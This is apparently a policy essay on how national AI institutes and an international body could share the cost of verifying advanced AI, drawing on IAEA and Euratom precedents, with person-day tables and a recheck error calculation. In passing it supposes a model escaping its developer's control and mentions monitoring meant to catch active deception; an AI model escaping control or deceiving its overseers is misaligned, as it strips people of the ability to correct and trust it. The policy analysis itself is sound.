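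The American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its parent agency wants to raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026).

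These bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Japan and South Korea also belong to it, according to Christoph. Members compare evaluation methods and work on shared methods and documentation standards, but the network does not inspect developers.

### Calls for an international system

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. He also asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that countries could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day, he told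 the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods "to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A smaller group of six governments and ten companies had already signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French President, Emmanuel Macron, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). By the next day, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had nine governments, with Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone added, but one fewer company. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

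The declaration's signatories promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and results. Oversight stays with national authorities, supported by independent evaluators. The Dutch version lists "verification" among the things that urgently need results, but the Canadian version does not, so the word may have been a late addition. The declaration does not specify who would pay for the evaluations, which in practice leaves each government and company to pay for its own.

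### What researchers have proposed

Most published designs for AI verification borrow from the IAEA and focus on what inspectors could detect. No published plan seems to divide the cost between national, regional and international bodies, and none of the main proposals seems to use Euratom or ABACC, the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, as a model for payment. The proposals do have implications for the cost, however.

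The "layers" in these proposals are usually different methods of checking, not levels of government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the IAEA's mix of inspections, cameras, environmental samples, satellite images and accounts as a model for controlling AI computing power. An international body that did all this itself would need a large budget from its members, but it would need less if it used national accounts, as the IAEA uses Euratom's.

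*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. This distinction is useful for dividing the work. A national institute could check a developer's declared tests on behalf of other countries. Those countries would have less reason to trust it on whether its own government was hiding a data centre, so an international body would probably have to do that search and pay for it.

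The most labour-intensive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. It would require AI chips to stay switched off if an international technical body had no other way to be sure they were not in forbidden use. In-person inspectors or another approved method would continually verify that the chips were off. The draft compares this arrangement with American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate unless government inspectors are on site.

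Keeping one inspector at a site around the clock would take three eight-hour shifts a day, or 3 × 365 = 1,095 person-days a year. That is nearly as many as the 1,200 or so that the IAEA spent in early 1995 at all the plants in the Euratom states without nuclear weapons. With so much staff time needed at one site, it would matter a great deal whether the host country or the international body employed the inspectors.

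*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual route, starting with national regulation and the network of institutes, followed by trial inspections of data centres and perhaps eventually an international agency. National governments would presumably pay for most of the early work. The paper also notes that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. Even if governments meet Guterres's deadline for a framework, inspections could take much longer.

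### Three ways to pay

The simplest rule is for each body to pay for its own work, as Article 15 of the 1973 agreement provides for Euratom and the IAEA. The main advantage is that existing bodies can start cooperating without a treaty on money or a price for each test. The rule also protects each body from the others' budget problems, so the American center's shortage of money does not stop the British institute from testing a model.

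But the rule puts the cost on whoever is willing to do the work. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States spends on its center, although the leading developers are mostly American. Careful testing benefits every country that uses their models, so British taxpayers are partly paying for other countries' benefit. A country with no institute pays nothing but has little say in what anyone tests.

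A common fund would answer this complaint. Governments would contribute according to their means, and the fund would pay for verification whichever body carried it out. This suits AI because a few developers supply much of the world, and people in a hundred countries may use the same model, whereas a nuclear plant serves mainly its own region. The fund could also pay for a capable inspectorate in a country that would otherwise neglect its own. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Contributions based on means would help poorer countries do the testing.

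The IAEA's finances show that a fund can suffer from arrears and frozen budgets, and that its largest contributors may expect to influence its priorities. If the United States and China stayed out, as they have with the Paris Call, the fund would lose their money and, more seriously, access to most of the leading developers. National bodies would also have less reason to keep costs down if others paid most of the bill.

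The international body could instead reimburse national bodies for the work it requests. Under the 1973 agreement, the IAEA can ask the Community to clarify a report at almost no cost to itself. A general reimbursement rule would remove that imbalance. It would also let a new agency with few staff of its own buy expertise from national institutes, which already have testers, computers and working relations with developers.

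Reimbursement needs a reliable way to tell requested work from work that the institute would have done anyway, because an institute short of money might describe its ordinary testing as a response to an international request. The arrangement could also compromise the international body's judgement, because the body would be a customer of an institute whose work it is supposed to check. The body would also have to stop requesting work if it ran out of money.

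### An illustration in person-days

Suppose a national institute and an international body each spend 1,000 person-days a year checking the same developer, for a total of 2,000. If they do the work once, recheck 20 per cent of it and spend 50 days on coordination, they need

1,000 + 200 + 50 = 1,250 person-days

This saves 750 person-days, or 37.5 per cent. If the institute does all the original checks, the international body does all the rechecks, and each spends 25 days on coordination, the institute works 1,025 days and the international body 225. If every day costs the same, they split the cost in that proportion.

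The host country's taxpayers pay for the institute and also contribute to the international body. We assume that they supply a fifth of the international body's income, somewhat less than the American share at the IAEA, and a fifth of any common fund. For the reimbursement rule, we assume that the international body requested 400 of the institute's 1,000 days of checks and pays for those.

| Arrangement | Paid by the national institute | Paid by the international body or fund | Final cost to the host country | Final cost to other countries |
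|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of checks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 |
| **20% rechecked (total 1,250)** | | | | |
| Each pays for its own work | 1,025 | 225 | 1,070 | 180 |
| Common fund | 0 | 1,250 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Reimbursement of 400 days | 625 | 625 | 750 | 500 |
| **80% rechecked (total 1,850)** | | | | |
| Each pays for its own work | 1,025 | 825 | 1,190 | 660 |
| Common fund | 0 | 1,850 | 370 | 1,480 |
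| Reimbursement of 400 days | 625 | 1,225 | 870 | 980 |

With 20 per cent rechecked and each body paying for its own work, the work the institute pays for rises slightly, from 1,000 to 1,025 person-days, even though the total falls by more than a third. The host country still saves 130 person-days overall because it contributes less to the international body, while other countries save 620. A finance ministry that looked only at the institute's budget would see no reason to cooperate.

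The common fund has the opposite problem. Compared with full duplication by the two bodies, it cuts the host country's cost from 1,200 to 250 but raises the other countries' cost from 800 to 1,000. Those countries might accept the increase if the fund gave them more influence or better information.

Reimbursement saves the host country 450 person-days and the others 300, assuming 400 days are requested. The two bodies could reach the same division without any payment by splitting the original checks and the rechecks equally, so that each works 625 days. But the international body would then have to employ people who could do half of the original checks.

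If distrust raises rechecking to 80 per cent, the total becomes 1,000 + 800 + 50 = 1,850 person-days, and the saving shrinks to 150 person-days, or 7.5 per cent. At 95 per cent rechecking, there is no saving. With 80 per cent rechecking, other countries would be worse off under reimbursement than with two separate sets of checks, because the international body would pay for 400 requested days and then repeat 320 of them. Both sides still save only when each pays for its own work, and the host country then saves just 10 person-days.

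The own-work rule also makes the body that distrusts the results pay for rechecking them. The international body's cost rises from 225 to 825, while the institute pays no more than before. This discourages needless rechecks. But it seems unfair if the institute caused the distrust, for instance by refusing to share its records, because other countries then pay for 80 per cent of the extra work.

The possible savings are greater when more bodies test the same model. Ten institutes working separately would use 10,000 person-days, or 1,000 each. If one did the full work and each of the other nine rechecked 20 per cent of it and spent 50 days on coordination, the total would be 1,000 + 1,800 + 450 = 3,250 person-days. If each rechecked 80 per cent, it would be 8,650. If they could all accept a single 20 per cent recheck by an international body, the total could be close to 1,250, plus the time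 needed to consult everyone. This saving is probably the best financial argument for creating an international inspectorate.

### Doing each task once

In Europe, the most effective way to save was to have one inspector do each task and give the result to both Euratom and the IAEA. This works only if both bodies accept the method and what the inspector checked stays the same until the other body relies on the result.

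AI testing can meet the requirement about methods because a tester can record every question and answer, so a second body can review the whole test and reach its own view. In this respect, a test record is more like the camera recordings from reactors than a weighing. The standard reporting format in the Paris Call would help, but it covers only non-sensitive findings. Results on biological or cyber weapons, which are among those other governments most need, are among the least likely to be public.

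The bodies' different purposes limit how much work they can share, because a test designed for one purpose may leave out what another body needs. The AI Office needs evidence that could support a fine, while the British institute wants to understand risks and advise governments. The American center's planned tasks include analysing advanced Chinese models.

AI meets the other requirement much less well, because developers change their models after testing. The nearest equivalent to a seal on a container is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, which can show whether someone has altered a model's stored parameters. It does not show whether the company has changed the model's instructions, connected it to new tools or removed a safety filter, any of which could make an earlier test result misleading.

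The two bodies would therefore have to agree on which changes require a new test. If the original checks took 1,000 person-days and a developer made four such changes a year, each requiring half as much work, the yearly total would rise from 1,000 to 3,000 person-days. Doing the checks once would still take less work than doing them twice, but any agreement that fixed the cost by assuming one test per model would soon be out of date.

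### Sharing instruments

Two inspectorates can share a camera because using it does not make it less accurate, and AI testing software is similar. The AI Security Institute publishes many of its evaluation tools, including Inspect, so other bodies can use them without paying to develop their own.

Test questions are different, because a model may do well on questions that its developer has used in training. CAISSI and the company Scale AI released 600 chemistry questions in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Max Fenkell of Scale said governments needed their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. Scale sells testing services, so it benefits if every government wants a separate test, but the concern is sound. The concern is also hard to reconcile with the public repository planned in the Paris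 Call.

Governments could publish the test software and keep the questions secret. They could divide the tests using the ownership rule for the J-MOX fuel plant in Japan, where each instrument has a single owner that maintains it. One institute could own a chemistry test and another a cyber test. Each would pay for its own test and could run it for the others without handing over the questions. But the other institutes would have to trust the owner's results or pay to write some questions of their own.

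### Agreeing limits on effort

The 1973 agreement could cap IAEA inspections because it had a unit of effort, the person-day, and a measure of how much there was to inspect, the effective kilogram. AI verification has no agreed equivalent of either. Person-days count only people's work, and a computer can run thousands of tests overnight with no one present. No known measure of a model reliably predicts how much testing it needs.

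Budget negotiations in the US Congress show how uncertain the right amount of funding is. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill authorising $20 million a year for the American center, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of technical experts, since the right number was also unclear. Several governments would struggle to agree on a shared funding formula when one legislature cannot settle whether its own institute needs $20 million or $100 million.

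They could still set temporary limits for each developer, for example on days of access to its staff and hours of computing time. They would need to review these limits often, because AI models change much faster than nuclear fuel plants.

Rewarding cooperation is easier without a formula, and the IAEA is meant to do this where Euratom's work is good. According to Christoph, the Commission plans to place more trust in developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose models and to send more information requests to those that do not. This could reduce the AI Office's workload, but it does not set a limit that other bodies could use to plan their budgets.

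### Agreeing extra costs in advance

Under Article 15, the IAEA reimburses extraordinary expenses only if it has agreed to do so beforehand. This arrangement requires a clear distinction between ordinary and extraordinary work, and enough time to request agreement before spending the money. AI verification bodies could meet both conditions fairly easily, since they would only have to agree on a price for one job at a time.

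Suppose a developer releases an update and an international body asks a national institute to repeat its biological tests. The institute could quote 30 person-days and a sum for computing time, and the international body could accept or refuse. Neither would need a general formula for the cost of testing AI.

In an emergency, such as a model escaping its developer's control or helping someone attack a hospital, a negotiation over 30 person-days could delay the tests. The bodies could set aside a small allowance that either can spend without asking, and settle larger bills afterwards. The 1973 agreement left "extraordinary" undefined, and AI bodies would avoid arguments by defining the term when they set up the allowance.

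### Rechecks, secrecy and distrust

The New Partnership Approach protected the IAEA's independence by letting it recheck some of Euratom's work. For the same approach to work in AI verification, the body doing the rechecking must have its own access to the evidence and be able to choose what to examine. Secrecy makes both much harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear inspections.

A developer might let a national institute study its internal data to estimate how fast its models are improving. The developer might then insist on redacting the most informative evidence from the published report, because that evidence could help its competitors.

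Everyone else would depend on the institute's conclusion, which would itself depend on data from the developer. An international body that saw only the published report could not recheck 20 per cent of the work. It would have to either accept the conclusion or ask the developer for access and redo most of the work, which would bring the total cost close to that of two separate assessments.

Letting the international body's staff read the full evidence at the institute's offices would avoid this. The IAEA accepted a similar arrangement for sensitive plant designs, which its staff can study on Euratom's premises. The developer would have to consent to this access, or a law would have to require it. Since August the AI Office has been able to compel access for its own evaluations, but that power does not automatically allow it to show the results to a foreign body.

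Small rechecks also have statistical limits. Suppose an institute tests a model with 600 questions, and another body checks the score with 120 new questions of the same difficulty, a fifth as many. If the model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 120) = 0.05

or five percentage points. The second body could not confidently tell a difference of less than about ten points from chance. In Scale's chemistry test the models generally scored about 50 per cent and the best about 67 per cent, so the recheck could distinguish a typical model from one of the best, but it would miss a slight exaggeration. Repeating 120 of the original questions would be a sharper test of whether the institute had reported the answers honestly. It would not reveal that the developer had trained the model on those questions.

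How much a second body needs to recheck depends largely on whether it trusts the first. For Britain, Japan and the EU, rechecking about 20 per cent would probably be enough, because they already work together in the network and none of them has an obvious reason to hide dangers in an American model from the others. The AI Office has a further advantage as a partner because, like the Euratom inspectorate, it answers to many states, and most of the leading developers it supervises have their headquarters elsewhere.

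The United States and China are a much harder case. The NIST budget request links the American center's expansion to America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". ABC News reported in November, citing two former officials, that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, and that critics feared political interference with its findings. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move there. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money, but such ties are unlikely to persuade the Chinese government that the center's tests of American models are impartial. American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese institute.

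For such rivals, even 80 per cent may be too little. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections of data centres feasible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits, whose highest levels of assurance they describe as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". A suspicious government would want the kind of assurance found at the top level, which includes short-notice inspections and monitoring designed to catch active deception.

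Argentina and Brazil dealt with their rivalry by inspecting each other's nuclear plants. The United States and China could in principle inspect each other's AI developers, with each country paying for the inspectors it sent. Commercial secrecy would be a serious obstacle. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. An Argentine inspector could check the uranium at a Brazilian enrichment plant without seeing the centrifuges, but a Chinese inspector assessing how quickly an American developer's models were improving would probably need the evidence that the company most wanted to keep secret.
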